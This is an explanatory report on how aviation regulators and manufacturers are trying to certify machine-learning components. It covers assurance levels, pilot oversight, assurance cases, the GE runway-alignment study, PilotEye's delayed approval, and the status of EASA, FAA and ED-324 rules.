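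The proposed Issue 3 may add another reason for a reduction. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that EASA would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. It would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. EASA (2026) still called the issue "Proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference. If the blog post is accurate, the general principle that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe would still hold, because the reduction would depend on the safety benefit, not on the component's place in a larger system.

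The argument for such a reduction is that conventional assessment counts the accidents a system might cause but not those it might prevent. Landing guidance that prevented ten accidents and caused one would be worth having, yet a strict assurance level could keep it off the aircraft. But estimating those numbers requires knowing how the component performs, and a lower assurance level provides less evidence of that.

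### The pilot as a safeguard

Many proposed learned components only advise the crew. In EASA's classification, the human makes every decision at Level 1 and must be able to intervene in the system's decisions or actions at Level 2. Adding the pilot to the fault tree as a second safeguard would assume that an accident requires both a wrong output and a pilot who fails to notice it.

Engineers may already have taken the pilot's oversight into account when they assigned a severity to the component's failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests cruising altitudes has level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. If the engineers also divided its error rate by ten, assuming that pilots notice nine errors out of ten, they would count the same protection twice.

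The safety assessment also considers the pilot's workload. In the severity scheme that Dalla Corte reproduces from ARP4761A, a significant increase in crew workload is enough to make a failure condition major, and an excessive increase makes it hazardous. A detector whose output the pilot must constantly check could therefore create a failure condition even if the pilot catches every error.

Whether the pilot can catch an error depends on the function. On a clear day, a pilot can compare the reported runway with the real one through the windscreen. In collision avoidance, the pilot often cannot see the other aircraft and is trained to follow the advisory promptly, so the pilot carries out a wrong advisory instead of catching it. The pilot also has little time to notice an error. The designers of TCAS II assumed that pilots begin to respond to a first advisory within five seconds. Two aircraft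 in HCAS can close by 2,000 feet in that time, four times the horizontal separation that defines a near mid-air collision.

Pilots become more likely to over-rely on a component as it improves. If guidance is wrong in one approach out of 1,000, a pilot who makes 200 landings a year will encounter an error about once every five years. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew simulated scenarios in which relying on automated systems could lead them to miss a problem or act on a wrong indication. Pilots made both kinds of error, and some later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had never appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this link was found only in a later analysis of the results.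 The experiment involved no neural networks, but it suggests that telling pilots to monitor a system is weak evidence that they will.

A fault tree that includes the pilot needs a measurement of how often pilots miss each type of error. Simulator trials can supply this, but pilots who have seen one inserted error will watch for the next, so only the first error shown to each pilot is a fair test. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that pilots miss at most one error in ten would take about 30 pilots, all of whom notice the error, and showing that they miss at most one in 100 would take about 300. The results would apply only to conditions and workload similar to those in the trial. EASA requires applicants to document users' expected training and skills and to describe operation when the system does not perform as expected. Trial designers could start from these documents.

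### A helicopter weight estimator

For a component that outputs a number, engineers must first decide how large an error counts as a failure. Mechouche, Fabre and Valot (2026), in *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe an Airbus network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. They trained it on data from helicopters in service and intend it for functions such as condition-based maintenance, which schedules maintenance according to the condition of the helicopter's parts. They follow EASA's guidance and address its safety assessment objectives for machine learning.

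A central part of the team's work is detecting inputs outside the ODD. The sensor data from a take-off form a set of long curves. The team uses functional principal component analysis to describe each curve by how much of a few typical shapes it contains. Engineers can then set limits on these few numbers and use conventional methods to check whether a take-off lies within them. This suits the safety assessment because EASA considers inputs outside the ODD relatively simple to detect when there are few parameters. The method could still accept an unusual take-off if the typical shapes do not capture what is unusual about it.

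Mechouche and colleagues report high accuracy on varied real flights, but average accuracy does not determine the probability of failure. An average error of 20 kilograms could mean an error of 20 kilograms on every take-off, or no error on 99 take-offs and two tonnes on the hundredth. For models that output numbers, Dalla Corte proposes a more suitable measure, the exceedance rate, which is how often a value exceeds a set threshold. He lists converting this rate into a probability of failure per flight hour as future work.

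For maintenance, whether errors are correlated between flights matters as much as their size. If the estimates are wrong by 5 per cent in random directions, the average over 1,000 independent flights will typically be wrong by less than 0.2 per cent. If a sensor on one helicopter makes every estimate 5 per cent too low, the average is still 5 per cent too low after 1,000 flights, and the maintenance system may leave heavily loaded parts in service for too long.

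## What would it take to use learned components where failure could be catastrophic?

The helicopter weight estimator supports maintenance, where engineers may have months to find an error. A system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown leaves a few seconds at most to catch one, and a wrong command could destroy the aircraft. Engineers would place such a function at level A, where EASA does not yet accept learned components.

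### The exclusion of levels A and B

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at assurance level A or B and its model learned from labelled data before entering service. They attribute the limit on assurance levels to little operational experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques for such critical uses. They expect EASA to revisit the limit as techniques improve. In the United States, NASA (2024) still listed defining sufficient evidence for a safety claim about a learned component in a safety-critical function as a research goal.

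The industry committee that drafted ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learned components, also planned to limit its first edition to levels C and D, because its members, who include regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

EASA says that its proposed Issue 3, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Neither that announcement nor EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference mentions a change to the exclusion. Allowing more automation does not by itself allow uses where failure would be more severe. For example, a system that sorts maintenance photographs unattended could be at level D, while landing guidance could be at level A even with an attentive pilot.

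The one-level reduction that *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes might bring a level B function down to level C, but it would not help with level A because the reduction excludes the most catastrophic failure conditions.

### Overarching Properties

DO-178C sets objectives for how developers write and check software. The Overarching Properties instead state what has to be true of the finished product, and the applicant chooses how to show it. The FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis for an alternative means of compliance where existing standards do not fit, as with learned components. A product needs all three properties:

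- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, judged against the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent is hard to show for a network because the written requirements are only part of its specification. The training data supply much of the rest, so a wrong label is comparable to a wrong requirement. Developers have to show that both the requirements and the data describe the right behaviour.

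Correctness runs into the limits of testing and proof, which are most severe for a network that works from camera images.

Innocuity is the most awkward of the three. Developers of conventional software can remove code that serves no requirement. A network that finds the centreline of a runway also produces an output when given an image of a road, a taxiway or nothing at all. No requirement covers those outputs, but developers cannot remove the weights that produce them, because the network uses the same weights to find the centreline.

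### A runway-alignment system at level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents arguments for all three properties. A team from GE did the work with FAA sponsorship, but the results are not FAA policy. The team had earlier applied the approach to a level D function and wanted a harder case.

The team scored four candidates and chose a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. Publishability and the complexity of the AI each had a weight of 9, safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. These weights suit a study of how to argue, but they mean the team did not look for a system with strong evidence behind it.

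The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose to the centreline. A conventional flight management system compares the three sets of estimates, decides on a correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

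The team used an existing network and a public dataset. The images come from a flight simulator and show the view from the right wing of a Cessna 208B moving along one runway. The team describes no data for the other two cameras. Before an image reaches the network, software crops it, divides it into 128 squares and keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each. This preserves white paint well and would preserve glare equally well. The researchers who built the network had simplified the images so that a proof tool could handle the network. If its first layer of 128 neurons holds the pixel values, the network has 2,290 weights and constants, about a ninth as many as one HCAS network.

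The team selected a version of the network trained on about 179,000 images taken in four kinds of light. The table compares its test errors with those of networks trained on images from only one kind of light.

| Test images | Error of the selected network | Error of a network trained only on that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.23 | 2.32 |
| Afternoon | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| Overcast | 2.73 | 1.17 |
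| Night | 15.74 | 21.59 |

Training on all four conditions clearly improved accuracy at night and reduced it somewhat by day. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 103.4 at night, so the selected network is much less fragile. But it was trained on all four conditions, and the test doesn't show how it would perform in fog or on another runway. The test images, taken once per second, amount to about seven hours of simulated movement.

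The error measure is also hard to relate to safety, because it combines the squared errors in position and angle. If it is their sum, in metres and degrees, then 15.74 could mean a typical error of 4 metres in position and none in angle, or 4 degrees in angle and none in position. The measure also does not give the largest error, which matters most for an aircraft near the edge of a runway.

### What the GE team demonstrated and what it assumed

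Paul and colleagues began with a functional hazard assessment and classed both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. They traced these failures down to the perception units and the networks. A network may give a wrong estimate when noise or tilt distorts the image. If a sensor changes over time, the filter may reject its images, and the network then gives no estimate.

A network can also be wrong about an ordinary image that it has not seen before. Developers expect some of these errors and may regard them as normal performance, but Paul and colleagues count any network behaviour as a failure condition if it can contribute to a failure at a higher level of the system. This rule is useful because without it, a network could meet its accuracy target and still cause an accident that the safety assessment had not considered.

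They wrote example requirements to address the failure conditions, then set out an argument for each property, with a claim and the premises that would justify it.

| Property | What the argument requires | What the team supplied | What it assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Complete, verifiable requirements and suitable training data | Example requirements and a simulator dataset | How to test whether data represent complex operating conditions |
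| Correctness | Suitable training, and tests of both the trained and the inference model on separate data | Average errors of the trained network | Tests on aircraft hardware, and identical image preparation at every stage |
| Innocuity | Identification and mitigation of every failure condition of the component | Examples of failure conditions and mitigations | A complete list, and a flight management system that meets its own requirements |

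The premises are general templates, and the team does not supply the evidence needed to complete them for this system. It shows that engineers can use a chain of requirements to connect a property of the network, such as its robustness to noise, to a catastrophic failure of the aircraft. It neither shows nor claims that the runway-alignment system is safe.

The example requirements show how much work Intent would still need. One requires each perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline during approach and landing. It sets no tolerance, so nobody can judge whether the errors in the test are acceptable. It also covers the approach, while the images show an aircraft already on the runway. None of the listed requirements covers the sideways distance, although the flight management system needs it. Engineers could correct these problems quickly, except perhaps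 the tolerance, which depends on how the whole aircraft responds to a wrong estimate.

Another requirement is that the training data include all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the network's output. This requirement cannot cover unknown variations. Paul and colleagues call it notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their work.

Three of their open questions concern premises that the arguments depend on: how to define abnormal images well enough to design the filter, how to quantify a network's probability of failure, and how to detect its failures during operation. Without answers, engineers can state those premises but cannot support them at level A.

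### How much rests on the networks?

The networks estimate only two numbers. Conventional parts prepare the images, compare the estimates and move the controls. Paul and colleagues would let developers certify these parts under existing standards. They also rely on the flight management system to catch wrong estimates from ordinary images, because a perception unit lacks the information to detect such an error.

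Their requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This can expose unrelated errors, but it has several gaps:

- If two networks make the same error, they agree with each other, so the condition is not met. A simple majority vote would then reject the correct estimate.
- The requirement doesn't give the length of a cycle. At 30 cycles per second, ten cycles last a third of a second. At one per second, the rate of the dataset, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 600 metres.
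- Announcing a failure helps only if someone can take over. The team suggests such systems as a backup for incapacitated pilots, and one of its two scenarios has no human who could intervene.

Suppose each network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 10,000, and one in 100 of these errors has a cause that produces the same error in all three networks, such as a misleading line of fresh paint. The system would then follow the shared error in one landing in a million. With one landing per two-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the accepted rate for a catastrophic failure. The three cameras view the runway from different places, but in the same light and weather.

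The input filters have a similar weakness. If heavy rain makes all three filters reject their images, this prevents misleading estimates but also removes the guidance, a loss the team also classes as catastrophic.

Most of the safety argument therefore still depends on the networks. The conventional parts can protect the aircraft from one faulty network, but in the example requirement they get the aircraft's position only from the three networks. Paul and colleagues do show other sensor data entering the flight management system. If a safety requirement used an independent position measurement that was accurate enough, much of the safety argument could depend on conventional equipment instead. EASA says that assurance effort should reflect both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI-based system, and both are high in the GE design.

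The FAA's broader study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The project team evaluated existing methods for verifying the network itself and for protecting the aircraft around it, including run-time assurance and contingency management, which plans what an aircraft should do when something goes wrong. It found the available methods insufficient, concluding that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainties in learned models and that safe use in critical systems will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommended AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

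### The hybrid ACAS Xu controller

The hybrid controller that Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built for ACAS Xu is a contrasting case. It combines neural networks with a stored table, and for Intent, its developers can cite the tables in the published standard.

To support Correctness, the developers have a proof for each box of inputs in which the networks may act, and the stored table covers all other inputs. The same proofs support Innocuity because they cover everything the networks can do inside those boxes, including unintended behaviour. Developers don't have to list failure conditions in advance or explain what individual weights do.

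The networks produce most of this controller's answers, but the safety argument depends little on how well they learned. If they were trained poorly, the controller would need a longer table of stored answers. No stored answers could replace the runway networks, so training those poorly would leave the aircraft with bad guidance or none.

The published proofs cover only some of the encounters that ACAS Xu has to handle. Collision avoidance is at level B, so even a complete set of proofs would not amount to a level A approval. EASA's initial limit depends on the assurance level of the items in the component, so it excludes both the hybrid controller and the runway networks, even though the evidence for them differs.

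### Can an assurance case persuade without being sound?

Arguments like those of the GE team form the core of an assurance case. Critics of assurance cases object that readers can be convinced by a well-organised argument even if a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow. The people who write the case usually want approval, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. A diagram of the argument looks complete when every box has a document attached, even if it omits an important hazard.

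The GE argument for Innocuity requires developers to identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate each one. Paul and colleagues then conclude "by contradiction" that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. The reasoning is valid if the list of failure conditions is complete, but they concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments. A reader who remembers the conclusion but not the footnote would be far too confident in it.

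An organisation can produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, without finding the hazard that matters. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The type had recently received a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the case had missed the key dangers and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The Nimrod had no neural networks, and this one example doesn't show that assurance cases usually fail.

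One reply to the objection is to include the doubts in the argument as defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim may be false, its evidence may be unreliable, or the evidence may not support the claim. For the claim that the runway networks are accurate enough, defeaters could include a landing in which they failed, the use of only simulated test images, and the possibility that a low average error hides a few large ones. The developers have to answer each defeater or show it as unresolved. Paul and colleagues cite 2025 work by Späth and others, who applied the Overarching Properties to three machine-learning systems and used defeaters to assess doubt. The technique makes known weaknesses harder to ignore, but it doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

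Independent reviewers can raise doubts that the developers missed, but their value depends on what they do. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and the official review criticised the adviser's work too. Reviewers who only read an argument can find gaps in its reasoning. If they can also run the network on images that the developers have never seen, they may find errors they would not have suspected from the argument. Paul and colleagues already require separate data for development and final verification, and a reviewer could hold the verification data.

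A third reply is to assess how much confidence the argument deserves. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) say in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that monitoring, formal methods, testing and simulation have had some success, but that it is hard to assess how well such measures work. They propose the concept of "assurance efficacy" to fill this gap.

At level A, even a small doubt about the argument matters. Suppose an assurance case has ten premises and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure of each. If their doubts are independent, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one premise is false. Now suppose that the system fails catastrophically once in 10⁹ hours if all the premises are true, and once in 10⁵ hours otherwise. The expected rate is then about

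0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour,

a hundred times the target, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To reduce that part to 10⁻⁹, the engineers would need to be 99.99 per cent sure of the whole argument. The 99.9 per cent for each premise is itself a judgement. For conventional software, authorities can compare such judgements with decades of service at level A, but the exclusion prevents them from gaining the same experience with learned components.

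## What have regulators accepted so far, and which rules are unfinished?

Authorities can gain experience with learned components only in projects where a failure would do less harm. Two examples are a small network that suggests cruising altitudes, at level D, and a camera system that looks for other aircraft, at level C.

### A cruising-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network. The FAA handles new technology like this through issue papers. An issue paper records a certification question that the existing rules don't settle, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they reach.

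Collins began with a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it described the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain (ODD), and explained how Collins had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

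Collins and the FAA chose a function with little potential for harm so that they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. A poor suggestion would usually just waste fuel. The pilot can ignore it, and an airliner normally needs a controller's clearance to change its cruising level.

Level D also avoids much of the technical difficulty. At that level, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tracing requirements down to the code, the two kinds of evidence that lose their value for a neural network. The agreement shows what the FAA wanted to see about data and training, but the FAA did not have to decide what should replace structural coverage at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network received no reduction in assurance for being only part of a larger piece of software. That reduction would have been small, since the only level below D is E, which has no objectives.

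The function is also easy to test, because the algorithm that the network replaces can presumably supply the right answer for any flight the developers choose, as the table does in collision avoidance. If the network made no unacceptable errors in a million computed cases, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 3 in a million for that mix of flights. A team testing a camera system, by contrast, needs recorded encounters with real aircraft, and collecting a million of them at ten per flight hour would take 100,000 hours.

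Darren Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant. It gives no figures for the network's size, its accuracy or the number of tests, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. The paper also concludes that the project shows that novel machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", which goes further than the agreement it describes.

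### An agreed method is not yet an approval

An approved issue paper specifies which evidence the FAA will accept. The applicant still has to produce that evidence for the finished equipment. If the FAA finds the evidence satisfactory, it can grant a TSO authorisation, which approves the equipment's design and production but not its installation. Installation needs a separate approval, such as a supplemental type certificate (STC), which covers a change to an existing aircraft design. Even then, no aircraft carries the equipment until an owner orders it and a workshop installs it.

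Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agreement on evidence for Recommended Cruise Level. They do not mention a TSO authorisation or an aircraft flying with the function.

Other companies can learn only so much from the agreement, because an issue paper concerns one applicant's project and the FAA does not usually publish it. A competitor with a similar network would have to negotiate its own agreement, although the FAA staff involved would know what they had accepted before.

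### PilotEye's moving target date

PilotEye is a much harder case because it works from camera images. It detects aircraft, drones, birds and other hazards, including gliders that carry no transponder, and alerts the pilot. The American avionics manufacturer Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean partnered to develop it in 2020, and Avidyne (2021) announced it the following year. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Daedalean supplies the neural-network software, which runs on Avidyne's computer and sends its results to Avidyne's cockpit display.

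The system is at level C, the highest that EASA currently accepts for learned components. In an early roadmap, Daedalean expected level C approval of both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, then an upgrade to level B in 2024 so that the system could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. EASA's limit rules out that upgrade for now.

According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate (STC) in December 2021, with EASA validating the project at the same time. The application covers many aircraft models. In April 2022 the FAA published an issue paper and EASA published its equivalent, a certification review item. Daedalean's roadmap lists both as milestones, but it does not state that the authorities had agreed on all the evidence by then.

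The expected approval date then moved repeatedly, and from 2023 onwards it was always about a year away or less. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was still aiming for that year. In February 2024, Daedalean told the trade publication *Aviation International News* (AIN, 2024) that it expected certification at the end of 2024 or early in 2025. In mid-2025 the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which presents the company's view. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same target in an interview at that year's Paris Airshow, published in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025).

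The audits suggest that these forecasts were optimistic. Authorities usually review airborne software in four stages: the plans, the development, the verification and the final results. By the middle of 2025, delegations from the FAA and EASA had made several week-long visits to Daedalean and completed two of the four audits. The third was to begin that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. If the audits followed the usual order, the regulators had spent three and a half years on the plans and the development, and had yet to audit the verification. In the verification audit, an applicant with a camera-based component has to defend the test data and the claims about new inputs. Daedalean allowed about half a year for that audit and the final one.

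None of these accounts explains the delays in detail, but Gouverneur's comments to AOPA suggest a likely cause. He said that nobody had begun a practical test of the new certification concepts before this project, and that the two regulators were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. This coordination may prevent disagreement later, but it also requires both regulators to accept an unfamiliar method before the project can proceed.

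Collecting data also takes some of the time. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean had divided the world into regions and was flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. The company checks the trained network on a separate dataset, then locks it so that it does not change in flight.

### Where PilotEye stands now

Daedalean is developing a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista, also at level C. AIN (2025) reports that the company applied to EASA for an STC under the rules for small helicopters, with the Brazilian operator Helisul as a first user. The application for PilotEye went to the FAA. In each case the other authority validates the project concurrently. If both projects succeed, they will test whether EASA and the FAA recognize each other's approvals.

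The latest first-hand statement about Daedalean is from January 2026, when the European defence manufacturer Destinus (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of the company for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus says that work on civil aviation will continue, but its press release gives more space to interceptors, cruise missiles and drone swarms. Gouverneur became head of military programmes. The release announces no approval of PilotEye or Ailumina Vista and does not say whether the remaining audits took place. Its standard closing paragraph calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, so it is weak evidence that one exists.

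The end-of-2025 target therefore appears to have passed without an approval, and PilotEye's status since then is unclear. An approval later in 2026 is possible. But when EASA described its AI work to a conference of aviation authorities that September, it listed guidance, a proposed rule, research and an ethics survey as recent achievements. It did not list a first certificate, which would have been an obvious item to include.

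| | Recommended Cruise Level | PilotEye |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | D | C |
| Agreement on evidence | FAA issue paper approved | FAA issue paper and EASA review item issued in April 2022 |
| Approval of equipment or installation | None reported | STC requested in December 2021, none announced by January 2026 |
| Aircraft in service with the certified product | None reported | None reported |

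EASA's approval of a runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliner does not by itself show that the agency has accepted a learned component. The approval could be mistaken for the first of its kind because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first AI applications might appear in runway overrun warnings, and then in traffic detection. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026), which reported the approval in July 2026, describes the system as using "predictive algorithms", a phrase that could equally describe conventional software. Manufacturers have sold overrun warnings without machine learning for years.

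### EASA's guidance and its first proposed rule

The methods that these projects use do not yet rest on finished rules. The main documents stand as follows.

| Document | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 systems | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems | Published in June 2026 for comment |
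| EASA notice NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September |
| Second EASA notice | Applies the general specifications to individual fields of aviation | Planned |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Principles for approving AI | First version published in 2024, no detailed rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for learned components | Draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 |

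The numbered levels describe how work is divided between human and machine. PilotEye would be Level 1 because it only assists the pilot. Its level C reflects how severe a failure would be.

EASA first published its concept paper in 2021. It uses the paper's objectives to write special conditions and certification review items for individual applicants, so it can assess a product before general rules exist. But applicants with long projects face changing expectations. Since Avidyne applied for PilotEye's certificate, EASA has published Issue 02 of the paper, a proposed Issue 03 and a proposed rule.

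EASA published the proposed rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) summarises it as general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The notice invites comments on the text and does not change any rule. EASA still has to respond to the comments and adopt a final version.

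Even then, a manufacturer of cockpit equipment would have only the general part. The second notice is meant to adapt that part to particular fields, whose needs differ. For example, an aircraft manufacturer obtains approval for a design that may fly for decades, whereas an air navigation service provider is responsible for a ground system that it can inspect and change more easily.

The notice also covers only assistance and cooperation, while the newest guidance, Proposed Issue 03, extends to operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA needs time to try out its ideas before turning them into rules, so companies developing more automated systems cannot yet rely on its published intentions.

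### What the EU AI Act requires of aviation

EASA's timetable depends partly on the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and covers far more than aviation. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Because aviation already has its own system of approvals, these requirements reach it indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes rules on AI systems that are safety components, in the fields of aviation that the article names.

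A manufacturer therefore meets these requirements mainly through aviation rules and deals with EASA. On its page about NPA 2025-07, EASA describes the notice as its response to the part of the Act that contains the requirements.

This spares applicants a second approval process, but EASA has to turn the Act's general terms into more exact aviation requirements. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify what that means for a traffic detector. An aviation rule has to link accuracy to how severe the consequences of missing an aircraft would be, and methods for doing this are still weak for camera-based components.

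### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA began looking closely at machine learning in 2021 and 2022, held a series of meetings with industry, and then published its roadmap in 2024. Several of the roadmap's principles explain why Recommended Cruise Level was an attractive first case. The FAA wants to use existing safety processes except where they clearly fail, start with narrow functions of low criticality, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights.

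The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose model is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. It plans to approve only learned AI at first. PilotEye counts as learned AI because Daedalean locks its networks before installing them. The FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and develop it must remain responsible for it.

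The roadmap does not list tests that applicants must pass. The FAA has been more specific in its meetings with industry, where it described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants should define requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column shows what each characteristic might mean for a traffic detector.

| Characteristic | The FAA's description | Possible question for a traffic detector |
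|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the output and the expected output in the data | How many of the labelled aircraft does it find? |
| Behaviour | Output both inside and outside the ODD | What does it report when the camera points at the ground? |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in prediction | How often will it miss an aircraft on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How certain is the stated miss rate? |
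| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Does a little blur make a detection disappear? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the data | Are there gliders against cloud, forest and snow? |

The list focuses on the product, since every item concerns the finished model or its data. But it sets no thresholds, and the last item is especially demanding for a camera system because nobody can list all valid images. The FAA also calls a model's output intended behaviour inside the ODD and unintended behaviour outside it, which is awkward because a detector that overlooks a glider on a clear day would then be showing intended behaviour. Applicants would have to deal with such misses under expected error.

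### The joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers hope that one standard will satisfy both authorities. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, authorities and universities. By mid-2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns about existing standards and a taxonomy of terms, but not the main document, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

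Like EASA's W-shaped process, it would add a layer for data, training and model verification. The existing standards for whole systems, software and hardware would continue to apply above and below it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checking whether the implemented network performs as well as the trained one does not fit into the software and hardware standards. Developers can verify that each program meets its own specification, but they can make this check only at a higher level, after integration.

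EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in September 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

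Even if the committee meets that date, applicants will have to wait for some of the practical help. The same page lists a target of 30 June 2027 for three companion reports, which will contain supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. The first edition is limited to levels C and D, so it would cover PilotEye but not collision avoidance.

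Even after the standard is published, each authority would have to recognise it as a means of compliance, as both did with DO-178C. Both have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for the rules the agency has to write under the AI Act. It also wants the standard to remain usable for air traffic management as well as aircraft, keep its full technical scope, and reflect a wide range of industrial experience. The committee could meet these conditions with enough time and examples.

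The FAA objects to the draft's approach because it thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The HCAS networks support this view, since their error rates differed even after identical training processes. But assessors still need process records to interpret test results, such as to see how often the developers had used the test set. A standard that both authorities accept will probably need to require process records and an evaluation of the deployed model.

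### Standards first or projects first?

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as standards first and the FAA's as applications first. EASA wants usable objectives before it approves products. Applicants then know what to aim for in their designs, and different assessors should ask for similar evidence. EASA also has to cover many fields of aviation, and it needs general rules under the AI Act anyway.

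The disadvantage is that EASA has to write objectives before anyone knows how to meet them. For example, EASA asked for quantified generalisation bounds, then commissioned research on whether developers could calculate useful ones. Objectives also take a long time to become rules. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, and in September 2026 it had still not answered the comments on its first proposed rule.

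The FAA prefers to learn from real applications and generalise later. This makes its requirements more likely to be achievable, because at least one applicant will have met them. A mistake at level D also does little harm. But each agreement covers a single project, and a new applicant cannot be sure that the FAA will ask for the same evidence. A series of level D approvals would also provide little guidance for level C, where DO-178C requires more and failures have more serious consequences.

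The two agencies differ less in practice. EASA uses special conditions and review items for individual projects, much as the FAA uses issue papers. EASA slides from November 2025, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), show that EASA's guidance draws on joint projects and first applications. The FAA lists industry standards among its principles and sends staff to the committees that write those standards.

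Because EASA relies on joint projects, Daedalean helped to develop the method by which EASA will judge its product, which will be among the first assessed this way. Daedalean's roadmap traces the concept of learning assurance to a proposal of May 2020 that EASA then used in its first guidance. Few other organisations had the necessary experience, and EASA has since consulted widely. But objectives that suit one company's networks may be harder for others to meet, or may overlook weaknesses that those networks do not have.

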